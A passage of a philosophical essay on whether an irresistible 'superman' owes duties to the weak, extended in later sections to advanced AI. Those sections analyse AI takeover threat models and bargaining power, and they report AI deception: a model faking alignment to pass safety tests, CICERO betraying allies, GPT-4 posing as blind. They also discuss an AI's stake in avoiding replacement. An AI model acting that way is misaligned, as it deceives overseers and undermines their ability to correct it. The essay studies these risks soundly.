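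Vanderschraaf worries that his theory may include too much. Without a Contribution Requirement, people might also have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

### Why the game does not reach a lone superman

The threat in these games is that others will stop helping. A superman who is never ill gains nothing from the collections, so he loses nothing when his colleagues strike him off the list. In Vanderschraaf's game, he would only ever be a provider.

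This alone would not free him, because active recipients could still destroy what he produced by rejecting his offers. He must also be able to keep his goods whatever they do. Every partner is then in the position of an inactive recipient, and they can all agree that he is guilty without this having any effect on him.

The game might restrain several powerful beings that need one another. The team of ten with the decisive weapon could agree that anyone who harms a townsperson loses the protection of his teammates. With the earlier figures, his nine teammates could make him lose 45, while he gains 2 from each person he harms. That would deter him if he could harm no more than 22 townspeople, but he would gain 1,980 by harming all 990, so the ten would need a much harsher penalty. If they are selfish, they would have no reason to agree on one, since each would do better if the whole team were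 free to rob the town.

So even when the strong depend on one another, the game shows only that they could protect the weak, and it does not show even this possibility when there is only one strong being.

### Duties that do not depend on strength

Kant held that the moral law applies to every rational being. One of his tests is whether a person could will that everybody act on the same principle. He argues that a man cannot will a world in which nobody helps anybody, because he will sometimes need help himself. This seems to exempt the superman, who never needs help and would lose nothing if everyone were free to kill whoever they could.

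Kant's requirement to treat people always as ends in themselves, and never merely as means, covers the villagers whether or not they can fight. They matter as ends because they can choose aims and reason about them. Von Wright says that his moral will also treats people as ends in themselves, but he makes love of man depend on their having similar powers, whereas Kant requires only that they be rational.

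Scanlon asks what people could justify to one another. The villagers can reasonably reject a principle that would let the superman kill them for the sake of a view, because they would lose their lives, whereas a principle forbidding the killing would deprive him only of the view. His ability to ignore them does not weaken their objection. If he would die without the valley's only spring, however, he would have a serious objection to a principle that kept him away from it, and it would be harder to say what he owed the villagers.

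Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, bases moral obligation on people's authority to make demands of one another. If someone is standing on your foot, you might tell him that it hurts and hope that he wants there to be less pain. Or you might demand that he move because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. When you make that demand, you treat him as answerable to you. Von Wright thinks that a command must carry an effective threat, so the villagers cannot command the superman. Darwall distinguishes authority from power, so on his view the villagers can have the standing to demand that the superman stop even if they cannot force him to.

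Darwall also argues that anyone who makes demands of others, rather than merely threatening them, is committed to treating them as having the same basic standing. A superman who resented a villager's disobedience, as if the villager owed him something, would be relying on the kind of relationship he denied when he killed people. Darwall could not accuse him of this inconsistency if he only used force.

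None of these philosophers makes a threat part of what gives the superman his duty. But each view does require something of him.

| View | Why killing the villagers is wrong | What the superman must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | It treats persons as mere means or obstacles | Act on principles that he has reasoned about |
| Scanlon | He could not justify a principle that allowed it to each of them | Weigh reasons and justify himself to others |
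| Darwall | They have the authority to demand that he refrain | Recognise claims and hold himself answerable |

A landslide that buried the valley would wrong nobody. The same may be true of a being that is very good at getting what it wants but cannot ask whether it should want it, or can understand a demand only as a prediction of what people will do. These views therefore also exclude some beings, and the first premise of the objection needs to be narrowed to the claim that an irresistible being wrongs the people it slaughters if it can understand moral reasons.

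With that limit, the inventor is bound, since he was an ordinary man until he finished his weapon and can still reason. A human dictator or a team of generals is bound for the same reason. Harman's invaders are a harder case. A Kantian will say they are acting wrongly if they understand why people object to being killed but do not care. If they can't understand such an objection at all, they are more like the landslide. In both cases, the villagers keep their claims against everyone who can understand them, so another being that could stop the killing might owe them that protection.

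### Wrong verdict or missing motive?

Critics of mutual advantage often complain both that the theory is wrong about what the superman may do and that it gives him no motive to restrain himself. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, notes that Vanderschraaf starts from Plato's separate questions of what justice is and why anyone should be just. Vanderschraaf answers both by appealing to people's interests. A Kantian or a contractualist can say what justice is without showing that it is in the superman's interest.

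The complaint about the verdict is strong. People are more confident that it is wrong to slaughter a helpless village or kill an orphaned baby than they are in any theory of where duties come from. If those acts are wrong, mutual advantage cannot be the whole of morality. It could still explain how selfish people of similar strength come to impose duties on one another, which is a large part of what von Wright set out to show. He would be wrong only in treating that explanation as covering every moral duty.

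The complaint about motive does not favour the rival theories in the same way. A superman could read Kant, Scanlon and Darwall, understand their arguments, and go back to killing. Kant would call him irrational, because Kant thinks reason alone can move a person to act. Scanlon would say that the superman had failed to respond to a good reason, which is a grave fault but need not be an inconsistency. Harman would say that he never had the reason, because sparing the villagers would not serve anything he wants. Even if Harman is wrong, the villagers would be no safer for having a justified complaint.

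The choice of theory could still affect what an undecided superman does. Suppose the inventor wants to do what is right and asks whether he may flood the farmer's land. Someone who believes only in mutual advantage can ask him whether he needs the farmer or happens to care about him. Scanlon could tell him to compare what the farmer would lose with what he himself would lose by not flooding the land, and the inventor could leave the land alone for that reason.

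## What do the weak lose if they are spared only out of mercy?

In the Gifford Lectures, von Wright describes a superman's kindness as closer to mercy than to justice, but he does not say what difference this makes to the people the superman spares. Suppose the inventor pities the farmer and leaves the stream alone. The farmer has his water, just as he would if the inventor owed it to him. But if the water is only a kindness, the farmer cannot demand it and has to hope that the inventor's pity lasts. If the inventor later builds his dam, the farmer cannot claim to have been wronged.

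### A world without claims

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, imagines a world called Nowheresville, where people are as kind as we like but have no rights. They have duties, such as obeying the law and giving to charity, but do not owe them to one another. A motorist must stop at a red light because the law requires it. If he drives on and hits another car, its driver has no grievance against him.

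Kind masters in Nowheresville usually reward servants who work well, and the servants are grateful. If a master gives no reward, the servants don't feel wronged, because the master was never obliged to give one.

If Nip has a right to something from Tuck, then Tuck must provide it *because* it is due to Nip. Nip can insist on it, complain if he doesn't get it, or release Tuck from the duty. A farmer with a right to the stream could let the inventor use it in a wet year in return for help with the harvest, but he would have no right to trade if he had water only because the inventor pitied him.

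On von Wright's account, an inventor who cares about the farmer has a self-imposed duty to him. But this duty comes from the inventor's own concern, and the farmer can neither call on it nor waive it.

Feinberg also shows how someone can have a duty concerning people without owing them anything. Hobbes's sovereign can harm his subjects but cannot wrong them, because he owes his duty to treat them well only to God. Some religious tracts likewise treat marriage vows as promises each spouse makes to God, not to the other. Feinberg compares such spouses to a small boy who kicks his brother. The boy may gladly apologise to his father, but he resents apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong. A superman who spared people only because a stronger being had ordered him to might likewise resent admitting that he could wrong them.

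Feinberg thinks that the ability to make claims is essential to self-respect. *Feinberg on Rights*, a set of Pomona College class notes, records an objection raised in discussion that people can also stand up for themselves by fighting or criticising. The farmer could call the inventor cruel without having any right to the water, but a passer-by could say the same, so the criticism would not express the farmer's own grievance.

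If Kant, Scanlon or Darwall is right about what the superman owes people, the farmer has a claim whatever the inventor thinks. The inventor is then mistaken if he regards his restraint as a favour, and the farmer may justly resent that attitude. But the farmer still has no way to make the inventor respect the claim.

### Is "mercy" the right word?

Mercy usually means leniency towards a person one may rightly punish. Seneca's *On Mercy* defines it as a superior's leniency towards an inferior in setting punishments. A judge shows mercy when he shortens a thief's sentence, but we would hardly call a man merciful for not robbing a stranger.

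A judge shows mercy by sparing someone a punishment they deserve, but the farmer has done nothing that deserves punishment. Calling the inventor merciful in this sense would suggest that he had a right to flood the farm and generously chose not to exercise it. Hobbes might accept this, since he gives the irresistible man a right to rule, but von Wright says only that the superman has no duty to refrain.

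"Mercy" can also mean kindness to someone over whom one has no authority, as when the Good Samaritan helps a wounded traveller. Von Wright probably has something like this in mind, since he says only that a strong being's "benevolent concern" is *more like* mercy. This wider sense fits a superman who heals the sick. It fits less well if he merely leaves people alone, and worse still if he is the only reason they are in danger.

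### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people who depend on another's goodwill are unfree, even if they are never mistreated. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where being free meant having no master. The Romans used the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave can do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice if he removes an option, penalizes it, deceives you about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He dominates you in that choice if he has the power to interfere more or less at will. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her in this respect, even if he lets her say whatever she wants. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects what Pettit calls the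 basic liberties, the choices a person needs to flourish in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this definition would make everyone unfree, since any two of *x*, *y* and *z* could join forces and enslave the third, and any large enough crowd could overpower any one person. Pettit replies that a dangerous group could form, but until it does, no group exists that is able to interfere. On his view, people who have not joined forces, and do not know that the others would support them, do not yet dominate anyone.

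The reply works for ordinary neighbours but not for the superman, who already has all the power he needs. He dominates people as soon as he is strong enough and knows it. Pettit requires this knowledge because someone unaware of his means of interfering cannot really use them, so an inventor who mistakes his weapon for a lamp does not dominate anyone. The farmer can be dominated without knowing it. If he learns years later that his neighbour had had such a weapon, he will learn that he was less free than he had thought.

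Pettit thinks people are secure enough, even if not perfectly secure, when they pass what he calls the eyeball test: they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of his power. Social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to stop a rich man from bullying a poor one. They would not restrain a superman who doesn't mind being shunned.

Kolodny objects instead to people being ranked beneath other people, which he calls subordination. As Pettit reads him, inequality of power subordinates someone only if the stronger person uses or endorses it, or the weaker person submits to it. A kindly superman could therefore stop subordinating his neighbours by refusing to think or act as their superior, as long as they did not submit to him. He would still dominate them unless he gave up his power or put it under their control.

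### Sparrow's friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's idea to artificial intelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence have concentrated on making it friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

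Sparrow considers several ways a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when that is good for us, but a benevolent dictator could do the same. It might also ask us what we want and then do it. Sparrow agrees that an AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks listening is only half of what freedom requires. A government must also be unable to proceed if its citizens remain unconvinced, and their final check on it is that they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that we could not overthrow one.

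Sparrow also expects people to behave like pets. Knowing that the AI's mercy might end, they would try to please it and find it hard to make plans without worrying about how it would respond. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet. On his view, then, freedom can be outweighed, and his conclusion depends on what we would get in exchange.

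### How much is non-domination worth?

Suppose a disease kills 20 of a valley's 1,000 people each year. Only the inventor can cure it, and he will stay only if he can keep his weapon. If there is a 1% chance each year that he turns on the valley and kills everyone, his staying would cause an expected 10 deaths in the first year and prevent about 20. Someone who looked only at that year's deaths would ask him to stay.

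If the risk that he stops being kind is 1% a year, the chance that he will still be kind after fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and if he stops, nobody will be left to recover. But if the annual risk were one in a million, it would be hard to tell parents that their children must die of the disease so that nobody has power over them.

Goldwater explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the unfreedom of a slave with a lenient master depends only on how likely the master is to interfere. On their view, a master who was almost certain never to interfere would take away very little freedom. Pettit agrees that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but he thinks they have a separate complaint about the power to interfere, however small the risk.

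Even if Pettit is right, the separate complaint may not outweigh the valley's need for a cure. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, makes this point against Sparrow by comparing two possible futures. In both, humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it prevents the slaughter. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the superintelligence in it dominates us.

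He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have without ruling out a being that would interfere only for the right reasons. He finds support in Anca Gheaus's work on parents, who inevitably dominate their children. If society took away all of a parent's unchecked power, children would lose care and intimacy that matter more to them than the extra freedom. Gheaus still wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can.

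The comparison with parents only partly supports Luck. Children grow up, and in the meantime neighbours and courts can step in if a parent becomes violent. Nobody could remove the valley's people from the inventor's care. Luck also stipulates in his story that the superintelligence will interfere for good reasons, but the people living under it would have to take that on trust. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

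### When a strong being's character rules out harm

Domination is the power to interfere *at will*. It is less clear that a being has this power if its character guarantees that it will never want to harm anyone. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child for fun, and we would not normally say that such a babysitter has the child at her mercy, though she is strong enough to hurt the child.

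Sparrow discusses an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm people, and admits that the case pushes republican ideas about liberty "to their limits". But he argues that we would still be unfree, because the AI could eat us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were *unable* to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this limit into a superintelligence, or that a being with it would count as a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt by arguing that people who are unable to want to torture others are still agents.

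The distinction between never wanting something and being unable to want it may not matter this much. If a master stays kind for life only because his moods happen to be kind, his slave has been lucky. But if a being refrains from harm because it understands what harm does to people and cares about them, its restraint is not a matter of luck, even if we can imagine it caring about something else.

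The weak, however, would have to know that the being had a fixed wish to help them. They would see only how it behaved, and a patient tyrant might behave the same way for years. Even if it did have that wish, it could be wrong about what was good for them, and they could not correct it. Von Wright thinks each person is the final judge of his own good, so he has particular reason to worry about a benefactor who cannot be overruled.

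### What creatures may expect of God

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God as well as to AI. By that argument, even a good God would dominate us, because nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore want God not to exist. Luck expects people who hope that God exists to reject one of the argument's premises instead.

Two recent philosophers of religion deny that God has the obligations to people that people have to one another. One of them, Marilyn McCord Adams, argues in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) that God is too different in kind from creatures to belong to their network of mutual obligations. She still thinks that a God who is good to people would make each person's life a great good to that person on the whole, even if the person suffers or takes part in horrors that seem to make life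 not worth living. God would have to give those horrors a meaning within the person's own life, and could not make up for them only by benefiting somebody else.

Mark Murphy argues in *God's Own Ethics* (2017) that the welfare of creatures gives God, as a perfect being, good reason to help them but does not require him to, so he may allow harms that a decent human would have to prevent. On his view, God would still never intend evil, either for its own sake or as a means. God could also freely commit himself to more, for example by making promises.

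If a flood destroyed the valley, Adams would say that its people could expect God to make their lives good to them in the end. Murphy would say that they could be sure only that God had not aimed at their ruin, unless God had promised them more. Both rely on God's goodness, so neither could say the same of a being that was merely very strong. A superman might share God's freedom from obligation but lack the goodness that makes that freedom safe for those who live under him.

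### How people treat those who cannot refuse

Economists have studied unforced generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. This gives the first player a selfish reason to be fair. If half of all people would refuse 20 out of 100 but everyone would accept 40, the first player would keep 60 by offering 40, but only 40 on average by offering 20.

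*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, 2004), a meta-analysis, found an average offer of about 40% of the money. *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Christoph Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred studies and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. Roughly 36% gave nothing, 17% divided the money equally and 5% gave it all away. People therefore give less when the other player cannot refuse, but most still give something.

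These dictators could only give or keep money. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List also let dictators take money from the other player. Both players started with 5 dollars, and the dictator received another 5 to divide. The table shows how many dictators gave anything under each set of options.

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something |
|---|---|
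| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 35% |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 10% |

When dictators could take everything the other player had, they took about $2.50 on average. They showed more restraint when both players had earned their money by working, and about two-thirds neither gave nor took anything. List's groups were small, with at most about fifty dictators in each.

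Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* He suggested that many people give in the standard game because giving seems to be what the experiment is about. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2013), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, recruited adults from the general population and made it clear who was entitled to the money. Even so, fewer people gave when they could also take. Cappelen and colleagues thought that dictators might be following a norm that depends on their options, or might want to show that they were not entirely selfish, which a dictator who can take money may do just by leaving it alone.

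It matters more to a superman's neighbours that he doesn't take from them than that he gives to them, so List's version with earned money is the most encouraging. It suggests that many people will respect what others have worked for even when those people cannot stop them. But the stakes were a few dollars, and the dictators knew that researchers would study their choices. They had also learned their habits of fairness in a world where other people could punish or shun them, and they returned to that world afterwards. A human inventor might keep those habits for a while after finishing his weapon, but a being that never lived among equals might never have acquired them.

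The averages also come from many dictators, each with power over one stranger for a few minutes. If a third of them take something, most of the strangers still keep their money. A single superman would have power over everyone at once, so if he were one of the takers, it wouldn't help anyone that most dictators take nothing.

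## Could an AI system come to stand where the superman stands?

Von Wright's superman is hypothetical, but several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work. Such a system would be in the superman's position only if four conditions held: people could not seriously set it back, it did not need what they supply, it would gain by harming them, and the harm would not be incompatible with any of its own goals. Here, a system has a goal if it reliably acts to bring something about, whether or not it has an inner life.

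The table shows what would protect people if one of these conditions failed.

| Condition | What protects people if it fails |
|---|---|
| People cannot impose serious costs on the system | They can threaten it, and so impose a duty on it |
| It does not need what they supply | They can withhold their work or goods |
| It gains by harming them | It has no reason to harm them |
| None of its own goals forbids the harm | It has a reason of its own to spare them |

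A system may meet only some of these conditions. Thompson's taxing monopolist fears nobody but still needs people's work. Sparrow's friendly superintelligence doesn't need people and wishes them well, though he thinks it would still dominate them.

A system could also leave von Wright's moral community long before it could defeat everyone. Suppose it keeps ten copies of itself in ten places, and people can find and destroy only one. They can then do it only a tenth of the harm they would do by destroying all ten. In the earlier example, a party left the community once others could do it less than 40% of the usual harm.

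### Could AI systems overpower everyone?

Hobbes relied on the fact that weaker people can join forces, and Hart on the fact that even the strongest man has to sleep. An AI system does not sleep, and its copies can join forces too.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that training a system for a year takes as much computing as running one copy for 200 million years. The same computers could then run 200 million copies at once, or about one for every forty people on Earth. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that even a system less intelligent than people could copy itself instantly and work around the clock. If the copies had the same goals and could coordinate, they might act as a single agent. Von Wright took comfort in the thought that society is stronger than the individual, but here human society would face a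 society of copies rather than a lone individual.

Software has no body, but it could earn money, hire people, break into computers and control machines. People could cut the power to a data centre if they knew which one the system was using. Shutting it down would be harder if it had spread to many places, some of them rented by human allies.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that negotiation relies on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep a stable peace because each could destroy the other. If one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty, it loses that reason for peace. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal with people only until it can take over.

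They also consider a more hopeful comparison: a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction without starving, so the prey has some protection. But AI is more like an invasive species that competes with native species for the same niche, because developers design it to do what people do. Even a long partnership can end when the stronger side finds a substitute for what the weaker side provides. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, the part that supplies most cells with energy, after it acquired a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

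Salib and Goldstein use a calculation to show why two sides might still prefer a deal to a war. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both therefore do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

The same calculation shows what happens as one side becomes stronger. Let *w* be the AI's chance of winning and *c* the share of resources that a war would destroy. The AI can expect *w*(1 − *c*) from fighting, so it will not leave people more than

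1 − *w*(1 − *c*).

If people and the AI were equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of what is at stake, people could keep up to 60% in a peace treaty. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they could keep at most about 2%. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take roughly 5% of the world's land, not counting farmland. A peace treaty might therefore leave people too little for most of them to live on.

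These arguments assume that AI systems become strong enough to take over easily. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that many classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on this assumption. If a takeover would be difficult, or if only a few ways of attempting it could work, a system has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose by failing. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AI with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, because powerful agents often do so with one another. But that argument concerns agents that are powerful relative to one another, which would not describe people and an AI they could do nothing to.

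### Would it gain by harming people?

An AI could gain by harming people even if it did not hate them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it continues to exist and controls more of its surroundings. People who might switch it off are then an obstacle. A weak system could gain by hiding its goals so that they do not switch it off, and a system that expected its makers to replace it soon might act against them even if it was likely to fail.

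Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more optimistic. He expects the first AI systems that can plan and act for themselves to appear well before any system could take over the world. Some will have goals that people do not share, but he thinks most of these would have no good reason to hurt anyone if the law let them pursue their goals openly. His example is an AI with roughly human abilities that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it could own property and trade, it would do better by working and buying paperclips than by stealing from or attacking people, who might then imprison it or switch it off.

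A reader replied in the comments that such an AI could gain even more by combining property with crime. Suppose it could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so the crime is worth the risk. It would refrain only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 50%.

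Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties fight because bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things. The reader answered that the bargain here would be extortion. The AI could demand the money in exchange for not starting the pandemic, then demand it again as soon as people had paid.

Barnett's argument is strongest for an AI that people can catch and punish, and he says that it does not cover every possible agent. It therefore shows how a system short of the superman's position might live peacefully with people, but gives no reason to think that a system in that position would.

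An AI that needed nobody might also want nothing that people have. Mohseni accepts that it could then leave people alone, but adds that they may also want to be able to correct it, and that it would accept correction only if it cared about them. Even without attacking anyone, an AI that could outbid everyone for land and energy would make people worse off just by buying those resources.

### How much control do people still have?

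Salib and Goldstein think that existing AI systems are too weak to compete strategically with people. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that people could switch off instantly. But GPT-4 is an old model, so we can infer little from it about how easily people could stop a more capable one.

Salib and Goldstein also cite tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. In one study, the AI developer Anthropic deliberately produced a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals to see whether it would hide them during safety tests. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed every test. The study shows how a system with such goals may behave, but it doesn't measure how likely an ordinary system is to acquire them.

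Unlike a superman, an AI system can be switched off, but only if its developers know what it is doing, it still runs on computers they control, and they are willing to accept the losses while their competitors carry on. Von Wright's three-person case has a similar need for cooperation, since *x* and *y* are stronger than *z* only if they act together.

AI systems also depend on people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair their machines. Bengio and colleagues think that a hostile system could gain influence even before robots can do this work, for example by paying people or by breaking into important infrastructure. But until robots can do it, a system that destroyed humanity would soon stop running.

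Mohseni recommends tracking this dependence as well as what AI systems can do. A system that does brilliant research might still need people to maintain every data centre, while a less brilliant system that controls factories and power stations might need nobody.

### The group that controls the AI

Von Wright thought the superman became more realistic if a team or a state took his place, and the same change makes the AI case more realistic. AI systems that reliably do what their owners tell them have no separate aims that could threaten anyone. As Mohseni notes, whoever controls the AI is then the party that nobody can resist. Bengio and colleagues also warn that advances in AI could radically increase the concentration of power.

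Rulers have always depended on other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can leak plans, so a ruler has to keep enough of them on his side. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, he could punish his subjects without anyone's consent.

The ten people with the decisive weapon formed a small moral community because they could still hurt one another. If the weapon is an AI that obeys only one of them and can do the other nine's work, he no longer needs the others and they can no longer threaten him. He therefore leaves their community, just as the team left the town's.

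Like the inventor, the members of such a group grew up among equals, know what it is like to be hurt, and can understand an objection to what they do. The people they rule may still want better protection than their rulers' memories of living among equals and being hurt.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, as a conscientious soldier would. But then the systems would not simply do as they were told, and the power of a group that relied on them to control everyone else would depend on the systems' goals. The inventor's weapon could be stolen, but it could not turn on him as an AI system could turn on the group. By relying on AI, the group could therefore put the AI in the superman's place.

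### Rights to make contracts and own property

Salib and Goldstein propose to reduce the danger by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. The systems could make contracts, own property and sue people who injured them. Salib and Goldstein defend these rights as a way to keep people safe, whether or not AI systems have any welfare of their own.

Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40% of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can pursue its own goals only if it prevents its replacement, so it has reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think both sides will end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by striking first.

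Threats do not solve the problem, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. Unlike von Wright's superman, whom nobody is strong enough to punish, this system does not fear punishment because people have left it with so little to take away. If it had property and future income, people could impose duties on it by threatening to take that property and income away.

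Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on many small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a new medicine. A promise not to destroy each other would be worthless as a contract, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Each exchange leaves both sides slightly better off, and a war would end all the exchanges. Salib and Goldstein show that this can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an *assurance game*, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. The table gives an example with invented numbers and lists the AI's payoff first.

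| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **AI attacks** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If people trade, the AI gets 10 by trading and 6 by attacking. If people attack, it gets nothing by trading and 2 by attacking. Let *p* be the chance that people will trade. The AI does better by trading when

10*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is more than one-third. People face the same choice, so each side needs some assurance about the other. Salib and Goldstein think that a law granting AI systems rights could provide it, because it would show that people intended to trade.

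If people's work becomes less useful and the AI gets only 5 from trading, it does better by attacking, whatever people do. Mohseni therefore replies that these rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking its agreements.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for a long time. They imagine an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible and that is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its machines, because people can live without chips and their work frees computing time for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it will prefer to do the work itself, since people also need energy. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it might just as well build enough chips that it no longer needs to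 hire people, and it would still need some reason not to use their land.

They divide AI systems into low-power systems, which people can reliably control, high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate-power systems in between. They propose rights for the moderate-power systems. They write that people "are dead either way" with the most capable systems, and they do not claim to have solved the problem of the superman.

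The rights might also help a moderate-power system become one that nobody could resist, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. A system would keep its other rights only as long as it did not increase its ability to harm people. They think the remaining risk is worth taking because, without rights, such a system would attack almost at once.

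That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose people would lose half of all wars with a moderate-power system. If denying it rights makes war certain, people face a 50% chance of disaster. Suppose granting rights prevents war unless the system becomes irresistible, in which case it attacks and wins. Granting rights is then safer as long as the chance of the system becoming irresistible is below 50%. But if war without rights is only 40% likely, because people might control the system or give it better goals, the chance of disaster without rights is 20%. Granting rights is then safer only if the chance of the system becoming irresistible is below 20%.

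### One law for people and machines

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) applies a similar idea to robots vastly more capable than people. He compares living among them to retiring abroad. A retired person has few skills to offer his new country and need not share its values, but he needs its people to respect his property. Hanson thinks that if robots keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they own.

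The robots would need a reason to keep protecting people under that law. Eriksson's objection to Vanderschraaf applies here too, because selfish robots could respect one another's property and write a rule that leaves out people with nothing to contribute.

But such an exclusion might worry some of the robots. New models will eventually overtake today's, and a robot that helps to rob people because they are obsolete sets a precedent for robbing obsolete robots. If the weaker robots realize this, they may defend people's property to protect their own. This gives people some protection even if they threaten no one, but only if there are many robots that can still hurt one another. It would not restrain a single system, or copies that all want the same thing and expect to be treated alike.

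Mohseni adds that once people have lost their leverage over an AI, a law can still bind it only if somebody enforces that law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that system's goals instead.

### Training on norms people could agree to

Contracts and laws are meant to change what an AI gains by pursuing its goals, not the goals themselves. Another proposal is to train AI systems to follow norms that people could agree to. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made an early case for this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue for principles that come from fair processes. Sydney Levine and colleagues, in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), suggest that AI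 systems estimate what the parties would agree to, using rules of thumb when a full answer would take too much effort.

These proposals do not require the AI to be vulnerable, because its training makes it follow the norms. But "what people could agree to" could mean one of two things. The first is the bargain that the parties would strike given their actual strength. Once Ada has built her unbreakable barn, she and Ben would agree to nothing, because she no longer gains from a pact. An AI that followed such bargains would owe people less as it became stronger.

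It may instead mean terms that the parties could justify to one another whatever their strength. Ben's objection to being robbed is then as good as before. Gabriel and Keeling's demand for fair processes points towards this reading. Developers who want norms that hold even when power is very unequal need to choose this reading deliberately, rather than treat the AI as one more party with interests to bargain over.

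Even with the right norms, a system might learn the wrong goal from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Suppose developers train a system to spare people by correcting it each time it harms someone. It might learn to spare people, or to spare only people who can correct it. Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, because developers can always correct a system they are training. The goals lead to different behaviour only when the system has become too strong for anyone to correct.

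Hume's remark about general rules suggests a more hopeful outcome. A system trained on human writing and corrections might keep following a rule against harm after the original reason for it had gone. But it might also learn how people behave when they have escaped punishment, since human writing contains many examples of this.

In some early experiments, AI systems betrayed or lied to people whose trust was useful to them. Salib and Goldstein describe how CICERO, a system Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke those alliances. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out software. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be a blind person.

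Both systems are old, and both had been given tasks that deception helped them to complete. CICERO's victims could also retaliate later in the game. To find out how a system treats people who cannot retaliate, experimenters would need to give it the same choice twice, once with people who can retaliate and once with people who cannot. They would also have to keep it from detecting the test. As in List's dictator game, they should let the system take as well as give.

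### An AI's motives are partly made by people

Von Wright asks what a superman would owe his neighbours, without supposing that they made him. An AI's developers influence what it will want before it becomes powerful. They can also decide not to build it, a choice the superman's neighbours do not have.

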